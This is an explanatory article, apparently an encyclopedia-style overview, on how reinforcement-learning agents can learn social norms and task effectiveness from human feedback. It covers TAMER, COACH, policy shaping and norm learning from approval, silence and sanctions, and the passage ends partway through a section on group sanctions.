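# Teaching reinforcement-learning agents social norms and effectiveness through human feedback

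## What is the difference between feedback on norms and feedback on effectiveness?

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give a learning robot or program (an *agent*) about its behaviour. Much of it is evaluative feedback, a person's positive or negative judgement of something the agent has just done. Effectiveness feedback is about how much an action helps the task. Social feedback is about whether the action is acceptable under the norms of the people involved, which are roughly the rules of conduct they hold one another to. An agent that works among people needs both kinds of feedback, and the two can conflict.

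If a robot has to fetch an order from a café counter while six people wait in line, the quickest route leads straight to the front. *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019) compared two route planners in a similar situation, with people lined up at a desk. The traditional planner sent the robot to the front of the desk, ahead of everyone, while the planner that also weighed social goals sent it behind the last person. With a physical robot at a doorway, the traditional planner again sent the robot to a place that cut the line, beside the first person.

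As a piece of route-finding, pushing in is hard to fault. The people in the line would see it differently. An action is *permissible* if the norms in force allow it, however useful or useless it is, and the robot's options then fall into four kinds:

| | Permissible | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Joins the end of the line and moves up with it | Pushes in at the front |
| Ineffective | Waits by the window, where nobody will serve it | Stops across the middle of the line and blocks everyone, itself included |

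A single "good" or "bad" is enough when the robot joins the line, which is both polite and effective, or blocks it, which is neither. When the robot pushes in or waits by the window, the judgements on norms and effectiveness disagree. Pushing in is fast but rude, so "good" is accurate only as feedback on effectiveness. Waiting by the window is polite, but the robot will never get the coffee, so "bad" is also accurate only as feedback on effectiveness. If the robot took this "bad" as feedback on norms, it would learn that standing aside offends people.

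The table simplifies effectiveness, which comes in degrees. For example, queueing for coffee is slower than pushing in, but it still gets the coffee. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, trained software agents with both kinds of feedback, using a number for effectiveness and a yes or no for permissibility. They regarded the yes-or-no as a simplification, because killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar, though both are wrong.

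Robot failures can be divided in a similar way. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) reviewed 201 videos from five user studies and sorted the error situations into violations of social norms and technical failures. These categories only loosely match those in the table, since a robot can be slow without any technical failure.

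### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numbers. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring the larger totals. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and each customer stand. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as moving one step or waiting. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number it receives for one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with later ones usually discounted:

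G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive.

Suppose the café robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the counter and nothing for any other step, with a discount factor of 0.9. If pushing in gets it there on the third step, the return is 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. If queueing gets it there on the twelfth, the return is 0.9¹¹ × 10, or about 3.1. A policy that maximises return therefore pushes in, and the algorithm that learned it has worked correctly.

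Researchers usually state such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from any state to any other under each action, and the rewards. It usually also includes a discount factor and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of moving between states depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

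In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that follows a plain MDP as "the ultimate rationally selfish agent". An action's value to the robot depends only on the reward for the change of state it causes, so the end justifies the means. In their example, a robot that delivers information gets the same reward whether it is polite or blunt, because the information arrives either way.

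It is mathematically possible to attach a negative reward to bluntness or to pushing in, but Malle and colleagues question how the designer would choose the number. Time and energy saved have units, and a kilowatt-hour saved today is worth the same tomorrow. The value of waiting one's turn has no such unit, may need to be reassessed in a new situation and can change over the years. They add that norms often refer to the past. "First come, first served" depends on who arrived when, which the current state of the room does not always show, and a state that records everybody's history soon grows too large to compute with.

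### Norms, preferences and values

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context, on the condition that enough members of the community demand this of each other and do in fact comply. In symbols:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, not the set of states. C is the context and A the action. D is a *deontic operator*, a term from the logic of duty. It marks the action as prescribed, permitted or prohibited. Its force, f, is how strongly people make the demand. Malle and colleagues mention a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is prevalence, or how far the community obeys. In the café, S is the customers and staff, C is ordering while others wait, and A is going to the counter ahead of them. D_f might be −0.8, and P might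 be close to 1 on most mornings.

Two parts of the tuple, deontic force and context, distinguish norms from preferences and values. Many people take milk in their coffee, but they don't demand that the next customer do the same, so taking milk is a widespread *preference* without deontic force. They do demand that the next customer get in line, which is a norm. A *value*, such as honesty, is an ideal that people can honour through many different actions, and it has no particular context. The norm "Tell customers when their order will be late" might express it. Drawing on the social sciences, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) similarly describes values as fairly abstract and holding across situations, and norms as setting out the conduct that people expect in specific situations.

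Malle and colleagues studied how specific norms are to a setting. They showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. For each of eight scenes, they collected the ten most common answers of each type. Seventy of the 80 prescriptions and 37 of the 80 prohibitions came up in only one scene. These figures probably overstate how specific norms are, because people may not list every norm they think applies, such as "no stealing" in a library. When the researchers showed another 100 people ready-made lists, the participants recognised a scene's own prescriptions almost unanimously, but they also accepted prescriptions from other scenes about half the time.

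Malle and colleagues also make the distinction between norm and task less sharp. They suggest treating "be efficient" as another norm, a mild prescription with a force of perhaps 0.3, so that efficiency and politeness share a scale. The suggestion has some merit, because a robot that spends a minute deciding at the counter is both slow and rude to the people behind it. But someone still has to find out how strong each demand is, and a person who knows only that a customer was annoyed cannot tell which demand the robot failed to meet.

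*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in terms of sanctions. A *sanction* there is any utterance or act that conveys approval or disapproval, and a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The pattern must also be generic, meaning that it holds across a large group of people who do not know one another.

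The two definitions agree about queueing but differ on other cases. Malle and colleagues require that people mostly obey the rule, while Leibo and colleagues require only that people sanction consistently. If everyone in a town voices a rule against littering but half of them ignore it, the rule is a norm under Leibo's definition and a doubtful case under Malle's. The definitions also differ on small groups. If one family insists on washing hands at the front door, Malle's definition can treat the family as the community and the rule as a norm. Leibo and colleagues don't call arrangements of that size norms, because they think the personal history of the people involved explains them better.

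For an agent that joins a small team, the broader definition of a norm is more useful. Alkoby and colleagues explicitly assume that norms are specific to each team, and a team of three is too small to be a society of strangers. Under either definition, though, one person's disapproval is weak evidence of a norm, because it may reflect a personal preference, such as a dislike of milk, rather than what the community demands.

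### Why a norm is not the usual safety constraint

Reinforcement learning already has a standard way to keep an agent from doing something however well it pays. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary kind, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the most popular. But pushing into a queue is not simply another cost.

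Alkoby and colleagues give two reasons for keeping norms separate. First, they argue that research on safe reinforcement learning assumes the rules are specified formally in advance, which leaves little for human feedback to add. Second, that research classifies an action as unsafe because of the state it leads to, but an action can violate a norm even when everybody would welcome its outcome. For example, having a million dollars is desirable, but stealing it is unacceptable.

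The argument about outcomes is right if safety means staying out of bad states, but it is too strong as a claim about the mathematics. The survey defines cost on pairs of state and action, so a designer can assign a cost to pushing in wherever it leads. The limit on total discounted cost is a poor fit for norms. If the discount factor is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 and each push has a cost of 1, a robot that pushes in immediately exceeds the limit. If it waits seven steps first, the discounted cost is 0.9⁷, about 0.48, and the robot complies, although no café has a rule that allows pushing in after a delay.

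Setting the limit to zero closes the loophole but creates another problem, because norms have exceptions. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study in which Awad and colleagues gave 403 people stories about cutting in line, including one about a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar. The stories varied in how long cutting would delay the others, how badly off the person would be if they waited, and whether cutting defeated the purpose of the line. A designer could write all of this into the cost function, but only if she thought of it beforehand. So the reason about where the rules come from is the stronger of the two, because people know norms and their exceptions but mostly haven't written them down.

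A robot can also satisfy an ordinary safety rule and still behave unacceptably. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one scene, a robot tried to clean between the first and second person in a café queue. People moved to make room, but the robot stood still, then turned directly towards one of them, and eventually went round. The robots' sensors were meant to prevent collisions, and mostly did. Brown and colleagues point out that the delays were short and that the airport considered the robots a success, but argue that avoiding collisions is too low a standard because small frustrations add up. The queue scene belongs in the bottom right of the table because the robot got little cleaning done there and disrupted the line.

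### Norms in a team that has just met

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of designing an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never met. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. The usual example is a drop-in football match among strangers. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to agree on roles or signals with its teammates, it can change their behavior only by acting alongside them, and everyone shares an objective, though individuals may have other aims that do not conflict with it. The usual alternative is to train all the agents together, but Mirsky and colleagues report that teams trained this way often work well together at the expense of working well with strangers.

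Research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly interpreted the common objective narrowly. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of the work assumes one reward function for the newcomer and all its teammates. If that reward counts only goals scored, shoving a teammate out of the way lowers it only when the team scores fewer goals as a result, even if the teammate resents being shoved. Alkoby and colleagues objected that an agent in ad hoc teamwork could serve the team's long-term interest while breaking the team's norms.

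Under the same assumptions, nobody can brief the newcomer beforehand and it has no power to impose its own rules, so the norms may have to come from its teammates. A designer can try to anticipate the norms. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) taught a network about queues using generated maps in which a U-shaped wall surrounds the line of people, so that the only path to the goal approaches from behind the last person. This works well for that sort of queue, but not for a shop where customers take a numbered ticket and stand where they like, because there is no line to put a wall around.

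An agent might also start with general knowledge. Leibo and colleagues argue that systems built on language models already have much common sense about conduct, and that one can tell such a cleaning robot to behave as a human janitor would. This is a serious objection to teaching everything by feedback when most of a society shares the norms, but a weaker one when the norms are local. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community with 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, such as queues that zigzag or form a staircase. A newcomer had to work out the norms from what the others did and from the public marks of disapproval that violations drew. In every test, the shortest path broke the norm. The best language model they tried finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of the tests.

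People in real cafés do not queue in staircases, so that figure is not an estimate of how well a robot would do in a real café. A robot with a language model on board would very likely know to join the line, but it would have to learn from the café's regulars whether they let someone with a crying child go first.

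## How does an agent learn effectiveness from a person's feedback?

A person can teach an agent by watching it and pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad", without programming it or writing a reward function. The agent then has to work out which of its actions the press referred to and how to change its behaviour. Researchers disagree about what a press means, so agents built on different interpretations can learn different things from the same press.

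### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns only from a human trainer's feedback and ignores any reward from its environment. The method assumes that the trainer has in mind a function H that assigns a number H(s, a) to each action a in each state s. The agent learns an estimate Ĥ of this function and uses it to choose actions.

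One of the test tasks was Tetris, in which the player fits falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear. An action there is the final placement of a piece. One round of training works like this:

1. The agent places a piece.
2. While the next piece falls, the trainer presses a key for approval or disapproval, or does nothing. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, let trainers strengthen the feedback by pressing again, up to 4 in either direction.
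3. If the trainer pressed a key, the agent compares the feedback, h, with its prediction Ĥ(s, a) and changes its model to make the gap smaller.
4. The agent predicts the feedback for every possible placement of the new piece and chooses the placement with the highest prediction.

The third step is *supervised learning*, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. The example here is a placement, and the answer is the trainer's number. The agent describes each placement by a list of numbers, φ, that capture how it changes the board, and it multiplies each number by a learned weight, w. After a press, it updates the weights:

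w ← w + α(h − w·φ)φ

Here w·φ is the prediction, and α is the *step size*, which sets how far one press moves the weights. Different placements share features, so one press also changes the predictions for placements the agent has never tried.

If the trainer gives no feedback, the agent leaves its weights unchanged, because she may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent doesn't experiment on purpose. If she keeps disapproving of an action, the feedback the agent predicts for it eventually falls below what it predicts for another, and the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but note that it isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions.

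### Which action a press is about

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so a press clearly referred to the last placement. In faster tasks, the agent has done several other things by the time a person reacts. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for a press among recent steps, using a probability distribution p(x) over the trainer's delay x. If a step began t₂ seconds before the press and ended t₁ seconds before it, its share is the probability that the delay was between the two:

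c = ∫ p(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

Their other task, Mountain Car, needed this method. A simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out, and the agent chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The latest step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast, and the three steps before it get 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The agent uses these weights to average the features of those steps, then makes a single update. The calculation assumes that each press is about a single step. Knox and Stone accepted that this would sometimes be wrong but expected the effects to be small, because the credit is still spread over several recent steps.

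### Why the agent does not need to look ahead

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. If the café robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the counter and nothing on the way, only the last step gains value at first. The algorithm then passes that value back through the earlier steps, multiplying it by a discount factor at each one. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 10 for the last step, 9 for the step before it and 8.1 for the one before that. This process, called *value propagation*, can take many attempts.

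A person watching the robot can see that its first step leads towards the counter and approve of it immediately. Knox and colleagues therefore compare a press to a noisy, slightly delayed sample of the expected return, rather than to a reward. If the trainer has already considered the future, the agent only has to choose the action that it predicts will get the best feedback now. Adding up later presses as well would count future consequences twice.

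Adding up presses can also teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a trainer gives the robot +1 for each step towards the counter and nothing for a step back. Three steps straight to the counter earn a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while stepping forward and back forever earns about 5.3. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which agents that treated feedback as reward often fell into such loops. A TAMER agent avoids this loop because it compares only the next press, which is 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back.

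A TAMER agent depends on its trainer's foresight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that she may misunderstand the task or wrongly predict what the agent will do next. If she approves of a neat Tetris placement that ruins the board ten pieces later, the agent has no other source of information to correct her mistake.

### The original results

Nine people trained Tetris agents for Knox and Stone, and at least a quarter of them could not program. After the trainers had practised for two runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone also tried Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best programs that learned without a trainer eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing in the first 500.

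These figures from 2009 show that the TAMER agents learned quickly but levelled off at a low standard of play. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The comparison also slightly overstates TAMER's advantage, since the count of three games leaves out the trainers' practice. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, the advantage was smaller, and a Sarsa agent tuned for a run of 20 attempts caught up after the first five.

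### COACH: feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would mean that H changes during training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, a safe detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

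Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an *advantage*, or how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from state s onward. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a café robot can carry a drink to a table by a slow, medium or fast route, with expected returns of 2, 5 and 8. If the robot nearly always takes the slow route, the medium route has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always takes the fast route, the medium route's advantage falls to about −3, and taking it deserves criticism.

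A COACH agent doesn't predict feedback. Each press changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α h ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that define the policy. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. As the agent adopts a good action, the advantage of that action shrinks towards zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without causing the agent to unlearn it.

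COACH also needs a rule for delayed feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues applied each feedback press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of one step, which was just over a second in its task.

On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used techniques that suited COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence about how ordinary users would do. A separate test shows more clearly why TAMER can forget. The researchers used many quick rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder.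 When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. That single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for staying still dropped and the robot drove forward.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if people give the advantage as feedback. But people can only guess the agent's policy from what they see, and the dog experiment fits the formula loosely. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts harsher feedback for dogs that had behaved well than for dogs that always took the detour, but the experiment found no significant difference between the two groups. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

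### Policy shaping: feedback as a label

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed that a press simply labels an action "right" or "wrong". They assume that the trainer knows the right action but that some labels come out wrong by accident. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then:

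C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, and two give about 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out and give 0.5, the same as no feedback at all. If each state has only one best action, praise for one action is also evidence against the others:

π_F(a) ∝ C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent rescales the results until they add up to 1. This agent also learns from the task's own reward, which gives it a second set of probabilities, π_R, for which action is best. It multiplies the two and rescales again:

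π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

This is the Bayesian way to combine independent sources of evidence. A source that gives one action a much higher probability than the others has more influence than one that gives them all nearly equal probabilities, and if C is 0.5, the labels have no effect. Some later designs make a similar adjustment but replace the trainer with a program that recognises norms.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. With constant and perfect feedback, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, where 0 means no improvement over the same learner without feedback. Adding the feedback to the reward instead scored 0.54. When labels came half the time and were 80% accurate, the method scored 0.13 in Pac-Man and 0.22 in Frogger, while a rival method that used feedback to bias the choice of action scored 0.25 and 0.09. A program generated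 all the labels, so the tests measured performance under random errors, which may not resemble the errors people make. Griffith and colleagues left the problem of delayed presses for future work.

### One press, three lessons

Return to the robot with the slow, middling and fast routes. Earlier in training, the trainer praised the slow route with two quick presses and the middling route with three. The robot now takes the middling route again, and she presses "good" once. With some invented but reasonable settings, the three methods respond as follows:

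| | Slow route | Middling route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, predicted feedback | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1.8 | 0 → 0 |
| COACH, probability | 0.60 → 0.46 | 0.30 → 0.44 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Policy shaping, probability | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.74 | 0.37 → 0.16 |

The TAMER agent had predicted 3 and got 1, so with a step size of 0.6 its estimate drops to 1.8. The slow route now has the highest prediction, so the robot returns to it. The COACH agent, with a step size of 0.5, shifts from the slow route to the middling one and leaves the fast one almost unchanged. The policy-shaping agent counts each burst of presses as one label, with C at 0.8. Its own experience favours the fast route, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. But it treats the praise as evidence that the middling route is best, so its chance of taking the fast route falls by more than half.

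The same button press can mean different things, so the designer has to decide in advance how to interpret it. COACH responded correctly if the trainer meant "better than usual", and policy shaping did if she meant "this is the right route". TAMER's response suits a trainer who keeps to a fixed scale, on which two presses are worth more than one.

### Work since 2025

A trainer's changing standards are still a problem, because the same score can mean different things early and late in training. An earlier system, GUIDE, uses the trainer's running score as a reward and trains a model to supply scores after she leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on it by turning the scores into comparisons between pairs of moments within a short time window, when her standards have had little time to change.

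*Pref-GUIDE* also reports that using scores directly as frequent rewards has worked very well in difficult visual tasks. This challenges the argument for never treating feedback as reward. The loop in the café example depends on how the trainer behaves. If she also gives −1 for each step back, stepping back and forth earns only about 0.5, and walking to the counter is once again the better option.

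Researchers also still use policy shaping. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses human advice to influence which actions an agent explores, even though the people giving it may be unsure. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists TAMER and policy shaping among methods whose support is mainly experimental, and credits COACH with a limited formal result. A method with a formal proof may still learn more slowly from real people than one without.

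### Feedback about one thing

TAMER, COACH and policy shaping each assume that all feedback is about the same thing. TAMER has one function H, COACH compares actions by one return, and policy shaping looks for one best action in each state. Alkoby and colleagues describe TAMER as assuming that people give feedback to make the agent more effective. TAMER's mathematics does not require this. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer could teach any behaviour the model can represent, which would include good manners. But they told their trainers to aim for the highest score, so the feedback was about effectiveness.

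Customers in a café have no such instructions. Suppose the robot pushes in, and one customer presses "good" because it was quick while another presses "bad" because it was rude. A TAMER agent moves its score for pushing in towards zero. A COACH agent makes pushing in more likely and then less likely again. A policy-shaping agent counts one "right" and one "wrong", which cancel out. Although both customers were correct, it treats their disagreement as an accidental error.

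## How does an agent learn a norm from approval and disapproval?

Suppose the café's customers agree to press "bad" only when the robot has been rude, not when it has been slow. The robot then has to learn from occasional presses which actions are permissible in which contexts. In machine learning, this is a *classification* problem. Each example is an action in a context, labeled 1 if somebody objected and 0 if nobody did. The robot uses these examples to estimate the probability that an action breaks a norm, including in situations where it has never had feedback, and avoids actions with a high estimated probability.

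The labels make norms hard to learn, although deciding only whether an action is permissible looks easier than learning effectiveness. TAMER and COACH agents learn nothing from a trainer's silence, which does little harm if the trainer also praises them. A norm learner that ignored silence might have only disapproval to learn from, and the rule "everything is forbidden" would fit that feedback perfectly. It also needs examples of permissible actions, and most of those come from moments when nobody complained.

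### What silence and reproaches are evidence of

Silence may mean that people approve, or that nobody was looking. Let q be the probability that somebody notices a violation and objects to it. Let e be the probability that somebody objects to a permissible action because of a private preference. If the robot starts at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action breaks a norm:

after silence: (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + (1 − e))

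after a reproach: q / (q + e)

If e is 0.05, one silence in an attentive café, where q is 0.9, lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.10. In a busy café, where q is 0.3, the same starting probability falls only to 0.42 after a silence but rises to 0.86 after a reproach. If the busy café's customers were so fussy that e was also 0.3, a reproach would leave the probability at 0.5.

An objection from a second customer, independent of the first, would raise the 0.86 to about 0.97. A second complaint from the same customer adds much less, because someone who simply dislikes robots will complain every time. An agent that wants to tell a norm from a private preference should therefore count how many different people object. Malle and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward function treats other people's personal preferences and the community's norms alike.

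The agent also needs a value for q. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, reports that the meaning of a trainer's silence depends on the instructions she was given. If she believes the agent takes silence as approval, the agent must interpret it that way to perform well, and likewise for disapproval. The survey also mentions methods that allow for a trainer who isn't paying attention. Nobody instructs the customers in a café, so a robot there would have to estimate q itself.

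Even when everyone sees an action, their silence doesn't fully reveal the norm. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, imagine a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody reacts. The child can conclude that throwing shells is permissible, but not whether it is optional or obligatory. Olson and Forbus use *Dempster-Shafer theory*, a generalisation of probability theory in which evidence can support a set of answers without being divided among them. The silence would support the set {obligatory, optional} as a whole. This difficulty didn't arise in their own program, because it learned from explicit sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus."

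The agent can't avoid the problem by copying what most people do, either. Olson and Forbus record how common a behaviour is separately from how acceptable it is, since cheating is common but few people would call it permissible.

### Offending first, and then not knowing what to do

An agent usually has to do something wrong before anyone reproaches it. In Tetris, a bad placement can at worst lose the game, but a robot that learns about queues by pushing in annoys people. The agent could watch others instead, but Malle and colleagues observe that prohibitions are hard to learn this way, because a community that obeys its norms provides few violations to watch. Asking people in advance also has limits. In their study of scenes such as libraries and beaches, participants listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and in the follow-up they were generally much slower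 to recognise prohibitions.

Malle and colleagues propose a practice game in which the robot suggests a plan in text or virtual reality, and people from the community where it will work correct the plan before it can harm anyone. They had not yet fully tested the idea. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes another approach, in which a person blocks a catastrophic action and the agent treats the block as feedback. This prevents the damage only if the person is watching at the right moment.

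A reproach also gives the agent little direction. Malle and colleagues note that one prescription is enough to tell an agent what to do, whereas a prohibition only removes an option. A robot told "don't push in" could join the line, wait by the window or leave the building. They also advise against rewarding the agent for each prohibition it obeys, because it is obeying countless prohibitions at any moment. Their planner would only penalize violations. But if only violations of prohibitions count, a robot that never moves would receive almost no penalties.

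Finally, the agent has to guess which part of the context led to the approval or disapproval. Malle and colleagues give the example of a nursing robot that should be quiet in a patient's room but answer the patient's questions and announce itself when it brings medication. If somebody objects when it speaks, the reason could be the room, the hour or that nobody had asked it anything.

### A robot that learns who owns what

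Giving the agent a small vocabulary of possible reasons can narrow its guess about why a person approved or disapproved. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) does this for ownership. In one example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The objection conveys that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why the robot should not pick it up.

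Their system stores these three kinds of information separately. It keeps a probability that each person owns each object, a list of what people have allowed or forbidden on particular objects, and a set of general rules, such as "forbid throwing away if anybody owns it". It assumes that anything no rule forbids is allowed. To learn a rule from single cases, it works as follows:

1. When a person forbids an action on an object, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything.
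2. It adds conditions, such as "if somebody owns it" or "if it is red". It looks for a version that still applies to the new case but to as few of the allowed cases as possible.
3. If the result applies to few enough allowed cases, the system adds it to its rules.
4. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system cuts an exception out of the rule, while trying to keep the cases that people did forbid.

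Without the allowed cases, the second step has no basis for narrowing the rule. A person can also state a rule directly. The system may then narrow the rule but does not widen it, since "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it" but almost never means "Don't touch anybody's stuff."

The robot can also reason in the other direction, from a reproach to a fact. For an object O, a person A and an action Φ:

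P(A owns O | Φ forbidden on O) = P(Φ forbidden on O | A owns O) × P(A owns O) / P(Φ forbidden on O)

Suppose the only rule is against throwing away owned objects, there is one possible owner, and the robot gives a 0.4 probability to her owning a can. Before anyone objects, the probability that the rule applies to the can is also 0.4. If somebody stops the robot from throwing it away, the updated probability that she owns it is 1 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, so the robot becomes certain that the can is hers. If there were also a rule against throwing away red objects and the can was red, the denominator would be 1 and the probability would stay at 0.4, because the colour already explains the objection.

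When someone protects an object that the robot thinks nobody owns, the robot could be wrong about the owner, or there could be a rule it doesn't know. Tan and colleagues used a rule of thumb to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of the instructions so far conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about owners.

In the measured experiments, a program supplied the feedback. Three agents each owned five of the 20 blocks in a simulated workspace, which had three hidden rules: don't throw away owned blocks, don't pick up the second agent's blocks and don't collect red ones. When the robot knew every owner and received every permission, its learned rules classified 99.5% of the permissions correctly. Accuracy fell to 78.7% when it received only a quarter of the permissions, and to 76.1% when it was also uncertain about the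 owners. Assuming that everything is allowed gave 58.3%. With less information, the learned rules often differed considerably from the true ones, so the robot could classify a permission correctly using a wrong rule.

Tan and colleagues then had the simulated robot learn while it worked. When told to throw everything away except where a norm forbade it, the robot averaged 6.32 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When the task was to collect everything, it averaged 6.30 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for the other robot.

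These results depend on the program correcting every mistake, including when the robot wrongly left a block alone, and naming the owner whenever ownership mattered. The robot could therefore safely treat the lack of a correction as proof that it had been right. In an office, people would notice a robot throwing away a photograph, but few would tell it that it could have thrown away the empty can beside the photograph.

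People gave the feedback only in a video demonstration with a real robot, a Baxter. The robot tried to throw away a red object, heard "No Baxter, that's mine!" and then left the other red objects alone, having correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person. Later it refused a second user's order to throw away one of the first user's objects, but obeyed when the second user claimed the object as exclusively his own. Ownership suits this kind of learning because society lets owners decide who may touch their things, so the robot can rely on one person's objection without asking whether others share it. It can't do the same with queueing, because no single customer has that authority over the line.

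### Learning from what a group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents learn from the whole group's disapproval. The feedback came from other learning agents, not people, in two simulated games where any agent could "zap" another at short range. A first zap froze the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards deducted 10 points and removed the target for another 25 steps. All the agents had access to a record of who had zapped whom and who had chosen not to zap.

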